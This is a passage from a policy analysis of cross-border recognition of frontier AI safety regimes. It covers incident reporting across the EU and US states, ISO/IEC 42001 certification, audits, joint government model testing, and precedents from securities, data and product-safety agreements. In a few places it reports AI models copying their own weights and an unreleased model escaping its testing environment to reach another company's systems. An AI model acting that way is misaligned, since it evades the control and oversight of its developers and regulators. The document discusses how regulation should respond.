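| EU | First report by March 6, then updates | Report on the death by April 20 |
| California | No report required | Report by April 25 |
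| New York | No report required | Report by April 13 |

The AI Office would therefore have known about the theft for more than a month before the developer had to tell either state. California's 24-hour emergency rule might not help, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident". Read literally, that term covers a theft only after someone has been hurt, even if the thief has announced a plan to use the model in an attack. A court might read it more broadly, because the California Legislature directed courts to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes. But a developer facing such a threat would be reckless to wait for a court ruling before reporting the theft.

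Whether California requires a report can also depend on whether a person or the model itself took the weights. The Code treats a model's attempt to copy its own weights as an insider threat, and a successful attempt would still be reportable in the EU within five days. In California, it could be reportable even if no one was injured, provided it met the state's test for deceptive models.

#### Sending the European report to California anyway

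After the March theft, the developer could voluntarily send OES its EU report. That would be sensible if the thief might use the model in California, but SB 53 makes it awkward. The state's reporting system must include the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the theft doesn't qualify.

A voluntary report could also have less legal protection than a required one. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law. A report of a theft that falls outside the definition of such an incident may not get that exemption, although another might apply. A developer worried about revealing how the intruder got in would have a reason not to report the theft. Legislators could remove that reason by extending the exemption to voluntary reports of near misses.

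California's OES and attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign regulators are not on that list, so the developer would normally have to inform the EU's AI Office itself.

California could also act against a company for breaking its own framework. OpenAI promises in its shared document to report incidents to the appropriate authorities by the required deadlines. If it reported a theft of weights to the AI Office a month late, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken its Californian framework, even though the state did not require a report of the theft. OpenAI could answer that its Irish company is responsible for EU compliance and that the promise covers only legal duties owed to each authority. Neither reading is obviously right, and OpenAI would avoid the dispute by stating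 more clearly which commitments apply under which regime.

California's whistleblower rules define an incident slightly more broadly, also counting a theft of weights that damages property. This helps determine which employees have special protection, because the law covers those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. The broader definition doesn't extend the developer's duty to report to OES.

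#### Escapes without injuries

A similar gap exists when a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had left its testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 requires a developer to report such an escape only if it hurts someone, causes catastrophic harm or meets the test for deception. In the EU, the duty to report would depend partly on whether the AI Office considered the escape a serious cybersecurity breach.

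In 2025, OpenAI wanted its signature on the EU Code to satisfy state requirements, but it has since become more favourable to state regulation. On August 22, 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring during training and stricter cybersecurity rules, and cited the July incident as a reason, according to Alex Goryachev. *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company now backs "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework. Compatible laws would make it easier to reuse a report, but a developer would still have to satisfy each state.

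## Standards, accredited audits and shared tests as common evidence

Similar laws make a report easier to reuse, but the regulator that receives it still has to decide whether to believe the developer. A certificate, audit or test result from an independent body could help if the regulator trusts that body. Manufacturers and laboratories already have a system for building such trust across borders, and accreditation bodies have begun to extend it to AI. In AI, the system so far covers how a company manages its work, which is only part of what frontier laws require.

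### How a certificate travels

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international management-system standard for AI. A management system is the policies, roles and routines a company uses to run part of its business. The standard is meant for almost any organisation. ANAB, one of the main American accreditation bodies, says on its page *ISO/IEC 42001* that the system's design depends on the organisation's size and objectives, and on whether it develops, provides or uses AI. A bank with a customer-service chatbot and a company training frontier models can therefore hold the same certificate.

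A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it against the standard. Certification bodies must also follow rules, for which the British accreditation body UKAS relies on two further standards, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for competence and impartiality, and ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for auditors of AI management systems since 2025.

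ISO/IEC 42006 treats consulting for a client as a conflict of interest, because the certifier could then be auditing its own advice. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which Indian assessors use, reproduces the exceptions, which allow a certifier to lecture on a public training course if it gives only generic information, and to check whether a client is ready for an audit.

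A national accreditation body then checks the certifier against these standards. The Standards Council of Canada, for example, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, and those that pass join an arrangement to accept each other's work. *FAQ / Information*, from the Hong Kong Accreditation Service (HKAS), says that HKAS's partners will treat certificates HKAS has endorsed as having the "same technical validity" as their own.

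That promise binds accreditation bodies but not governments. A regulator can ignore a foreign certificate unless its own law refers to the arrangement, as some product rules do. When the international arrangements changed in 2026, NATA's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) told Australian regulators that references in their regulations should also change over time. None of the three state frontier laws appears to contain such a reference.

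### The global arrangement does not yet name AI

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run the global arrangement for certifiers, and a sister organisation ran one for laboratories. On January 1, 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both organisations and combined their arrangements.

Whether the arrangement covers ISO/IEC 42001 depends on the level of recognition. IAF's *Scopes* calls certificates "equally reliable" when the certifiers follow the same rules, and "equivalent" when the certified companies also meet the same standard. Management-system certification as a whole is recognized only as "equally reliable". Each standard must qualify separately as "equivalent", as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security have done.

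Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006 is on IAF's final list. IAF's *GA Resolutions* record that the arrangement grew in 2025 to include anti-bribery and compliance systems, but they mention no extension to AI. Global ACI did not add the two standards when it took over from IAF. Its *Approved Resolutions Second General Assembly* (2025) carried over the schemes IAF had listed by December 31, 2025.

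The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, a regional group, has moved faster. APAC (2025) lists both AI standards among the documents it endorses, and APAC (2026) includes AI management systems in an overview of its scopes. But a regional group can endorse a standard before all its members have qualified to use it under the regional arrangement. ANAB is a member and accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, yet in August 2026 its *International Recognition* did not list AI under either the global or the regional arrangement.

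A foreign accreditation body has reason to trust the general methods of a certifier that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the global arrangement does not seem to guarantee that these AI certificates are equivalent to local ones. Global ACI could add that guarantee, and accreditation bodies would then have to qualify for it individually. After the IAF added anti-bribery systems to its arrangement, it recorded extensions for 24 bodies, including ANAB and UKAS.

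Certifiers get accredited country by country. BSI, a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that it had added an American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to its British and Dutch ones. This is only weak evidence that accreditations are not fully recognized across borders, because a certifier may also want a local accreditation to win local customers.

### What a certificate leaves out

Even if it were fully recognized, ISO/IEC 42001 would not test a model. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that the standard requires policies, roles and risk controls instead of assessing a single tool. The company also has a large say in how much risk is acceptable. When NIST, the US standards agency, compared a draft of the standard with its own AI guidance, it matched the draft's risk assessment clauses with processes that depend on "the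 organization's risk tolerance".

Suppose one developer refuses to release any model that gives dangerous biological help in more than 1 percent of its tests, and another accepts up to 10 percent. Both have written down their limit, put a senior manager in charge and kept records of every decision. Both could obtain a certificate, and a regulator that saw only the certificates would not learn which company had the stricter limit or how any model had scored.

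The same weakness appears under EU rules for high-risk AI systems. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the AI Act. Article 17 requires a provider to verify and validate each system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the process and lets companies select their controls. Article 17 does not apply to frontier models as such, but the AI Office would have the same problem because it also needs information about individual models.

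| Frontier duty | What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could support | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use of international standards (California) | The standard is a clear example | That following it reduced catastrophic risk |
| Maintain internal governance | Roles, reviews and records exist | That managers made sound decisions |
| Set and apply risk thresholds | A process for assessing risk exists | That the thresholds are safe |
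| Evaluate a model (EU) | Staff have a procedure to follow | What the model can do |
| Protect model weights | Security is part of managing AI risk | That a capable attacker would fail |
| Report incidents | Staff know whom to tell | That they reported a particular incident on time |

ISO/IEC 42001 is at least an international standard in the ordinary sense, so it answers California's question about standards better than the EU Code does. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would be more relevant to the security of model weights and would have firmer international backing. With either certificate, the regulator should check which parts of the company it covers. A certificate for a sales platform would be of little use if the weights were on a research cluster outside its scope.

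At most, a regulator could reasonably use these certificates to skip some governance questions and spend that time examining the model. That would help an office with few staff, but the developer would still have to provide its framework, model reports and incident reports.

### Who may audit a frontier developer

Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, come closer to what frontier regulators need because the auditor checks compliance with duties written for frontier developers. Cooley, a law firm, notes that the auditor must have appropriate expertise, assess the company's internal controls and identify material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send the report to the state.

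The FRONTIER Act would create two layers of review. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a firm would audit each large developer's compliance every year. That firm must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, and its pay cannot depend on its findings. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier.

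The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor, because it would have to decide whether the company's protections are adequate. The bill defines adequate protections as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a licence, the verifier would submit its methods and its staff's qualifications to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It could lose the licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

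Outside evaluators under the EU Code examine the model itself. They need adequate information security and expertise in both model evaluation and the risk they are testing for, but no public authority licenses them.

| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act auditor | FRONTIER Act verifier | EU Code evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the company met its framework and transparency duties? | Has it followed its own framework? | Are its protections adequate? | How does this model perform in tests? |
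| Independence | No financial interest in either direction | The same, and no pay linked to results | Independence from the AI industry | Independence from the developer |
| Competence | Appropriate expertise | Experience with frontier safety experts | Methods and staff reviewed for a licence | Expertise in the risk and in evaluation |
| Timing | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months | For a model, unless an exception applies |

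An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier would not automatically qualify for any of these jobs. It may know how to audit a company's procedures but not be able to judge a test for biological weapons risk. The conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers are stricter in one respect, though. A firm paid to help write a developer's framework might still pass the part of the Illinois test that concerns financial interests in the developer, but ISO/IEC 42006 would count that help as consulting.

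### One audit for three regimes

A single report is unlikely to satisfy Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the EU Code, because they require different findings. If a company fully followed a weak framework, its Illinois audit would find no violations, but the federal verifier should find its protections inadequate, and an EU evaluator might never need to read the framework.

One firm could still combine much of the work. It could interview staff once, collect one set of records, and reuse the results of its EU model tests in separate American reports. The Illinois audit and the federal compliance audit overlap the most, since both examine whether the developer has done what it promised.

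The federal requirement of independence from the AI industry could rule such a firm out, because a firm that audits several frontier developers might earn nearly all its income from the industry even with no stake in any of them. The FRONTIER Act would leave the details to regulations, including how verifiers must disclose their funding. If the Under Secretary counted audit fees as dependence, specialised firms would struggle to get a licence, but excluding the fees would weaken the rule's protection against pressure from a verifier's largest clients.

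A firm that did both the testing and the verification might also have to judge its own tests. Suppose it tests a model for the EU and finds that the model gives little help with cyberattacks. Six months later, as a federal verifier, it has to decide whether the developer's assessment of that risk is adequate. It would have a reason to defend its earlier result. Separate teams could reduce the problem, but a regulator might reasonably want a different firm.

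Timing would be easier to coordinate for audits than for model tests. A company could schedule its yearly audits for the same month, but an EU evaluation has to fit a model's release, and the developer might replace that model before the next audit.

Developers may also hesitate to share audit reports more widely than they must. Cooley warns that the reports could give regulators a guide to a company's weaknesses and become evidence against it. The AI Office could read the redacted version that Illinois requires, but it would have to ask for the redacted details. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed verifier from most US lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, but not from lawsuits in European courts. The verifier might therefore not want a European regulator to rely on its report.

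The July version of the federal bill would probably displace Illinois's audit rule, but all three regimes could apply to the same company if Congress let stricter state rules stand. Regulators could then agree on a common core, such as a list of records to examine and a standard way to describe what the auditor saw, and leave each legal conclusion to a separate report. Accreditation bodies could check that auditors are competent to produce that core. Someone would first have to write a standard for this work, because ISO/IEC 42006 covers only the auditing of management systems.

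### When governments test the same model

Government AI institutes have tried to produce shared evidence by testing models together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot for what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently.

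Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, as well as attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

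The safeguards did not work equally well across languages and types of harm. Another AI model judged the answers and people reviewed them, but the automated judge was more reliable in some cases than in others. The participants concluded that tests need translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and more careful checks on the prompts given to the automated judge.

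A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models.

These exercises are good evidence that the testing method affects the results. They are weaker evidence of how large the differences would be for a frontier model in 2026, because the early ones used much less capable models and mostly tested for everyday harms. No exercise tested whether a model was below a legal threshold for catastrophic risk.

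### Accepting another country's result

A regulator's decision can depend on how well an automated judge works in the language of the test. Suppose a model is tested in English and Kiswahili and gives harmful answers to 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests in each language. The judge catches 27 of the English answers but only 15 of the Kiswahili ones, so the reported rates are 2.7 percent and 1.5 percent. If the limit is 2 percent, the model fails in English and passes in Kiswahili, although it gave harmful answers at the same rate in both.

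The number of attempts can matter even more for agents. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of completing a cyberattack on each independent attempt, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A laboratory that allows one attempt and another that allows ten could both test the same model correctly and publish very different results.

A regulator should therefore be slow to accept a foreign finding that a model is safe, because the tester may have used easy prompts, given up early or missed harmful answers. A finding of danger is easier to accept. For example, if a model gives working instructions for an attack during a British test, an expert at the AI Office can examine them without having to agree with the British testers about sampling or translation.

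To rely on a reassuring result, the regulator would need the exact version of the model, its safeguards, the prompts, the number of attempts, the answers and the grading rules. It could then regrade a sample and repeat the tests most likely to change its decision. Even with these checks, it would still be reusing evidence, which could take far less time than starting again.

Other fields have gone further by accrediting laboratories and making them measure the same sample to see whether their results agree. The global accreditation arrangement already covers testing laboratories and the organisations that run these comparisons. The joint exercises resemble these comparisons but have no agreed correct answer or pass mark. AI evaluators would need both before an accredited result could be of much use abroad. They would also need to keep some prompts secret, since a developer could train a model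 to pass a published test. Governments may refuse to share tests that contain classified information about weapons.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate".

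The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular model, and two signatories could test the same model and disagree about whether it was safe enough to release. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also signed the EU Code, which already includes outside evaluations and deadlines for incident reports. The Call could matter more in Canada and other places where the Code does not apply. The Call's alerts might also warn a government about an incident that its own law does not require a developer to report, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

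## What recognition agreements in finance, data protection and product safety show

No government yet accepts compliance with a foreign frontier AI law in place of compliance with its own. In other fields, governments have recognised each other's filings, safeguards and inspections for decades. Four of these arrangements show what helps recognition last and what tends to end it.

| Arrangement | Test | Who decides | What it recognises | Result |
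|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Canada securities disclosure, 1991 | Adequate protection for investors | Securities regulators on each side | Documents prepared under home rules | Still in use |
| EU data adequacy for the United States, since 2000 | Protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | American safeguards for personal data | Court struck down two decisions; a third is in force |
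| EU equivalence for Swiss stock exchanges, 2017 | Equivalent rules and supervision | European Commission | Swiss exchanges as places where EU firms may trade shares | Lapsed in 2019 |
| EU-US agreement on conformity assessment, 1998 | Competence to check products or factories | Both governments, sector by sector | Tests, certificates and inspections | Worked in telecoms; drug inspections followed after a 2017 revision |

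### Canadian filings in American markets

Since July 1991, large Canadian companies have been able to sell securities in the United States using documents they prepared for Canadian regulators. American companies can do the same in Canada. This arrangement, called the multijurisdictional disclosure system, is the closest precedent for frontier AI laws, because securities law also relies on companies to publish information about themselves and penalizes them if it is misleading.

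The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and its Canadian counterparts each adopted their own rules to create the system. The SEC first compared Canadian regulation with its own and concluded that relying on Canadian documents was "fully adequate for the protection of U.S. investors", according to its *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025). The two countries' rules did not have to match; the SEC's chairman at the time, Breeden (1991), said in his *Opening Statement* that they differed in detail but shared the purpose of giving investors enough information to make a decision. He considered Canada's accounting and auditing standards vital. The SEC still made companies selling shares reconcile their accounts with American accounting rules, because the same business could report different profits under each country's rules.

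A Canadian company puts its Canadian prospectus inside an American form that adds warnings for American investors and usually names a US agent who can receive legal papers. According to the British Columbia Securities Commission's *Guide for Use of the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System by Canadian Issuers* (2001), Canadian officials review the prospectus, and the SEC generally does not unless it has reason to believe there is a problem.

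Only established companies qualify. Under the original 1991 rules, a company needed at least 36 months of reporting to a Canadian regulator. To sell shares, it also needed a market value of at least C$360 million, including C$75 million held by outside investors. In 1993 the SEC cut the reporting period to 12 months and dropped the total market value test, but kept a minimum for shares held by outside investors. Canada has a similar size test for American companies. The BCSC's *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* (1998) explains that large companies attract enough attention for the market to price their securities from public information.

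Each country can still punish misconduct. American antifraud law applies to anything a Canadian company sells in the United States. Canadian regulators can halt an American company's offering, and they may treat a breach of an American requirement as a breach of the equivalent Canadian one.

The Canadian system is still in use, but the SEC has not created a similar one for any other country. For the 2023 fiscal year, 146 Canadian companies filed annual reports under it. The SEC discussed mutual recognition with the EU and Australia in 2008, and in 2025 it was still asking the public whether to create another such system. It warned that assessing each country's rules would take a lot of staff time, and that it might be slow to respond when those rules changed. Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime* reported in mid-2026 that the SEC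 had not finished its review.

### Two data agreements that failed in court

Under EU data protection law, companies can send personal data to another country without special safeguards if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "adequate" protection to mean protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The foreign rules can differ from the EU's, but they have to work in practice.

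In 2000 the Commission adopted Safe Harbor, its first decision for the United States, which let American companies certify that they followed a set of privacy principles. The Court struck it down in 2015, in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The companies' promises did not bind American intelligence agencies, and Europeans had no effective legal remedy against surveillance. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. The Court struck that down too in 2020, in its second Schrems judgment, because American surveillance still went too far and the new complaints official was not an adequate substitute for a court.

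A company could therefore keep every promise it had made and still lose its legal basis for moving data because of its government's powers. Companies had to turn to other legal tools, such as standard contracts approved by the Commission.

The Commission adopted a third decision in July 2023, after the United States had limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but the court refused on September 3, 2025. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), the General Court judged American law as it stood when the Commission made the decision, although the Court of Justice had previously considered later changes too. If the Court of Justice returns to that approach, it will also review American law under the present administration when judging the decision.

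Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, including that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent. In November 2026, Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported that officials on both sides remained confident and did not think the decision was at risk from the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That case concerned the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' privacy promises. Because these officials run the arrangement, their confidence is weak evidence of how the Court of Justice will rule.

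A decision recognising a frontier AI law could fail in a similar way. If the Commission accepted Californian incident reports because a competent state office reviewed them, a later cut to that office's budget could undermine the decision even if every developer complied. The three states' test for a federal standard would not detect the problem, because it does not cover enforcement.

### How Switzerland lost its equivalence

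EU investment firms must generally trade shares on EU venues or on foreign ones that the Commission recognises as equivalent. The Commission recognised Swiss exchanges in December 2017, but only for a limited period. It later extended the recognition to June 30, 2019, then let it lapse.

Agence Europe's *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired on Sunday 30 June* (2019) attributes the lapse to a lack of progress on a framework agreement on wider relations between Switzerland and the EU. In *Viability of Swiss stock exchange infrastructure protected* (2019), the Swiss Bankers Association complained that Switzerland had long met every requirement for permanent recognition. The association had an interest in the outcome, but the dispute about the framework agreement was not evidence that Swiss supervision had worsened.

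Switzerland had prepared for this and, from July 1, 2019, stopped EU venues from trading Swiss shares. Little or no trading in those shares then remained in the EU, so EU firms could buy and sell them in Switzerland without breaking the EU rule. The ban protected the Swiss exchange but closed a market to its European competitors.

The EU has never restored the recognition. Instead, it changed its trading rule to cover only shares with a European identification code. Loyens & Loeff explain that most Swiss shares have Swiss codes, so EU firms no longer needed an equivalence decision to trade them in Switzerland. The Swiss government lifted its countermeasure on May 1, 2025.

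A developer relying on an AI equivalence decision could face the same risk in a trade dispute. A longer notice period would reduce that risk, as would a rule that the Commission may withdraw recognition only for AI safety reasons. The Commission would have little incentive to accept such a rule, since an expiry date gives it bargaining power. A developer would be safer if the underlying duty were narrow enough to make recognition unnecessary.

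### Radios, electrical goods and drug factories

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement on May 18, 1998. It covered six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and drug manufacturing. Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, neither side accepted the other's standards or technical rules. A European laboratory could test a product for the American market, but only against American requirements.

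This worked in telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. The US trade representative's list, *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, includes decisions naming approved assessment bodies in both sectors. A laboratory can measure a radio's interference against a numerical limit, and a competent laboratory elsewhere should get the same result. The US communications regulator was also willing to let private bodies certify equipment.

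The electrical safety part of the agreement stalled because the US workplace safety regulator kept its own procedure for approving laboratories. European laboratories still had to go through it, so they gained little from the agreement. Assessing medical device manufacturers required more judgment, since an inspector has to decide whether a manufacturer's whole quality system is good enough. A draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000), set out a programme to build confidence between the two sides before they relied on each other's reports. A joint FDA report shows they were still working on implementation in December 2002.

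Recognition of drug factory inspections took even longer. The FDA (1998) said in its proposed rule that it might "normally endorse" inspection reports from European authorities that it found equivalent. It first had to assess each country's inspectors, and the original arrangement never fully took effect. The two sides revised it in 2017. FDA staff observed European audits of national inspectorates, while the Commission assessed the FDA. The FDA had recognised inspectorates in eight EU countries by November 2017, and it recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019. The FDA can still inspect European factories itself.

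Frontier AI audits resemble drug inspections more than radio tests, because an auditor has to judge whether a company's protections are good enough. Governments could follow the FDA and send officials to observe each other's audits before relying on them. They would do better to recognise a competent auditor or inspectorate than a finding about one model, which the developer might replace a few months later.

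### Four conditions for recognition

Four conditions recur in these cases. The two sides need comparable aims, each needs evidence it can check, their regulators must be able to share confidential information, and either side must be able to withdraw. An arrangement that lacks any one of these is fragile, though meeting all four does not guarantee success, as Switzerland found.

California and the EU have comparable aims in regulating the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but California's frontier law leaves out manipulation and fundamental rights. The EU could therefore recognise Californian work on the risks both address, but not a whole Californian report.

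Evidence is a bigger problem. Canadian officials review a prospectus before American investors rely on it, but California does not approve a developer's framework or transparency report before publication. If the EU simply accepted these documents, it would be relying on the company's word. California would have better reason to trust an EU model report, because the AI Office receives the full document and can demand access to the model.

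The Canadian size test would not solve this. Investors and analysts watch a large company closely because they can lose money on its shares, and share prices react to new information. Outside researchers also watch large AI developers, but they often cannot see the most important test results. The largest developers may also build the most dangerous models, so a size test would give the lightest review to the companies whose mistakes could do the most harm.

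The EU is closer than California to being ready to share confidential information with foreign regulators. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange such information under an arrangement that protects it adequately, while SB 53 gives California no such power for incident reports. Breeden considered close cooperation between investigators essential to the Canadian system. Even governments that distrust each other can sometimes arrange access to sensitive records, as the United States and China did in 2022 for inspections of audit firms.

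A right to withdraw is easy to write into an arrangement but hard to use without harming companies that relied on the arrangement. The SEC warns that a changed assessment of a foreign country's rules could be "highly disruptive". A frontier AI arrangement could require several months' notice before withdrawal, except in an emergency, and require developers to keep the records they would need to file a full report at home.

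#### A possible arrangement between California and the EU

The simplest arrangement would copy the Canadian form. A developer would publish a summary of its EU model report and attach a Californian supplement covering what the EU document might leave out, such as the risk of a model committing serious crimes without human oversight. California would treat the two documents together as a transparency report, and its ban on misleading statements would still apply.

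California would have to amend SB 53 before it could accept EU documents, since the law's designation clause covers only federal ones. The benefit would be modest because developers can already reuse their EU tests and much of their text. They would mainly gain certainty that California would accept the format.

Recognition in the other direction should wait until an American authority or independent auditor checks the reports. Illinois's audits will begin to provide such checks in 2028. The AI Office could observe some of these audits, compare the results with its own findings, and then decide which parts it no longer needs to repeat.

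#### An arrangement between the United States and the EU

The US federal government currently has no general frontier AI law whose results the EU could recognise. A federal arrangement would be stronger if Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, with federal incident reports and licensed verifiers. The US and EU governments could then assess each other's auditors, as they did with drug inspectors.

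An agreement with the US federal government might not exempt a company from state rules. When the SEC began to accept Canadian documents, state securities regulators had to adapt their own rules. The 2001 British Columbia Securities Commission guide warns that an offering could still need registration and review in each state where the company sold its securities. A US-EU agreement on frontier AI could likewise leave a developer with duties in New York and Illinois, unless those states accepted the agreement or federal law overrode their rules.

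### What a US state can agree with a foreign government

The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress to enter into an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute about a state boundary, the Supreme Court said that states need consent only for agreements that increase their power at the expense of the federal government. How far this limit on the consent requirement applies to agreements with foreign governments is less settled.

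California linked its market for greenhouse gas emissions with Quebec's, so companies in either place can use permits issued by the other. This is a form of mutual recognition, and California law required the governor to find that Quebec's programme was at least as strict as the state's own. The federal government sued in 2019, arguing that the agreement was unconstitutional. A federal district court rejected its arguments in 2020, finding that the agreement was not a treaty and did not need the consent of Congress, partly because either side could leave. The federal government later dropped its appeal, so no higher court has ruled on the question.

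A similar agreement on frontier AI might survive, particularly if it created no joint body and let California leave at any time. It would be safer still for California to act unilaterally, with the legislature letting a state office accept certain EU documents and later revoke that acceptance, without promising the EU anything. The EU could decide separately, much as the SEC and the Canadian regulators did.

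Even a unilateral decision could fail if it conflicted with federal foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi period, because it interfered with the president's efforts to settle claims on those policies through agreements with European governments. If a president negotiated an AI agreement with the EU that left model testing to federal agencies, a separate California arrangement on testing could face the same objection. Congress could also remove the conflict by preempting the state law that the arrangement was meant to satisfy, but California would then lose its power to act.

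Sharing information is probably the easiest place to start. California's privacy agency signed a cooperation declaration with its French counterpart in 2024, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could seek a similar non-binding understanding with the EU's AI Office. California's legislature would still need to let the Office of Emergency Services send confidential incident reports abroad.

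### Could developers choose the weakest regime?

Developers now have little choice about which frontier AI laws they follow, because these laws usually apply wherever a company makes its model available. Recognition could give them more choice. If California accepted compliance with any of five foreign laws, a developer could choose the one with the easiest tests or the least active regulator. The failed Illinois bill SB 3444 would have come close to allowing this for the frameworks of other states.

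The best evidence on this risk comes from the SEC's treatment of foreign companies outside the Canadian system. The SEC exempts them from some American requirements, including quarterly reports, without first checking whether their home country has good rules. It had assumed that most of them would face meaningful regulation at home. In the 2023 fiscal year, however, a third of the 967 companies filing the main annual report for foreign issuers were incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which requires much less continuing disclosure. About 55 percent did less than 1 percent of their share trading outside the United States. The main rules many of these companies faced may have been American ones written on the assumption that another regulator was in charge.

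These figures show how an exemption can remain in force after the assumption behind it stops being true. They do not prove that companies moved to the Cayman Islands to avoid disclosure, since tax and company law also influence where companies incorporate. The SEC notes that relatively small companies account for most of the change.

Two regulators can also each rely on the other to regulate the same company. Israel exempts some companies listed in both Israel and the United States from its own reporting rules and accepts their American filings instead. The SEC relaxes its rules for foreign companies because it expects their home countries to regulate them. Investors may then get less information than either regulator would require of a purely domestic company. The same could happen with frontier AI if the EU's AI Office accepted a risk assessment largely because the developer had already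 published it in California, and California then accepted that EU assessment.

The Canadian system has better safeguards. The SEC examined Canada's rules before accepting them, and only companies organised in Canada with a record of reporting there can use the system. Home regulators review the documents, but the host country can intervene and enforce its own antifraud law. These safeguards appear to have worked. The SEC still monitors the system and did not propose changing it in 2025, though it did not publish evidence then that investors do as well with Canadian documents as with American ones.

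The EU's data rules relied on the courts to enforce a strict test. Judges did so twice, but Safe Harbor had operated for 15 years before the first judgment. A court ruling years later would be a poor safeguard against a risk such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so regulators would need to check some reports themselves while the arrangement was running.

The 1998 agreement largely avoids the problem, because a product still has to meet the importing country's rules. A company might choose a more lenient laboratory, but it cannot choose weaker rules. Both governments therefore control which assessment bodies qualify, and can challenge or suspend them. This is a good reason for recognition in frontier AI to begin with audits and tests, and to leave each government's limits on acceptable risk unchanged.

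Requiring a real connection with the recognised regime would also help. The SEC has considered making foreign companies do a minimum share of their trading abroad, but it worries that they could "game" a 1 percent minimum by setting up a small foreign market. A 5 percent minimum would be harder to evade and would disqualify only slightly more of the 943 companies its staff studied (588 instead of 519). California could apply the same idea by accepting an EU model report only if the developer had released that model in the EU and the AI Office had received the full report. It could also refuse any EU finding that rested mainly on the developer's own Californian documents.

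## How Chinese filing works and whether it accepts foreign compliance

In China, the provider of a new public chatbot normally has to wait for the internet regulator's answer before launching it. Frontier developers in the three American states and the EU can release a model without anyone's approval. The Chinese regulator can therefore examine a service before the public uses it, but it looks mostly at what the service might write and pays little attention to the catastrophic risks covered by the American state laws. The published rules give no credit for complying with a foreign law, and there is no public sign that the regulator has ever given any.

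### Three procedures with similar names

English-language reports often use "registration" for three different procedures.

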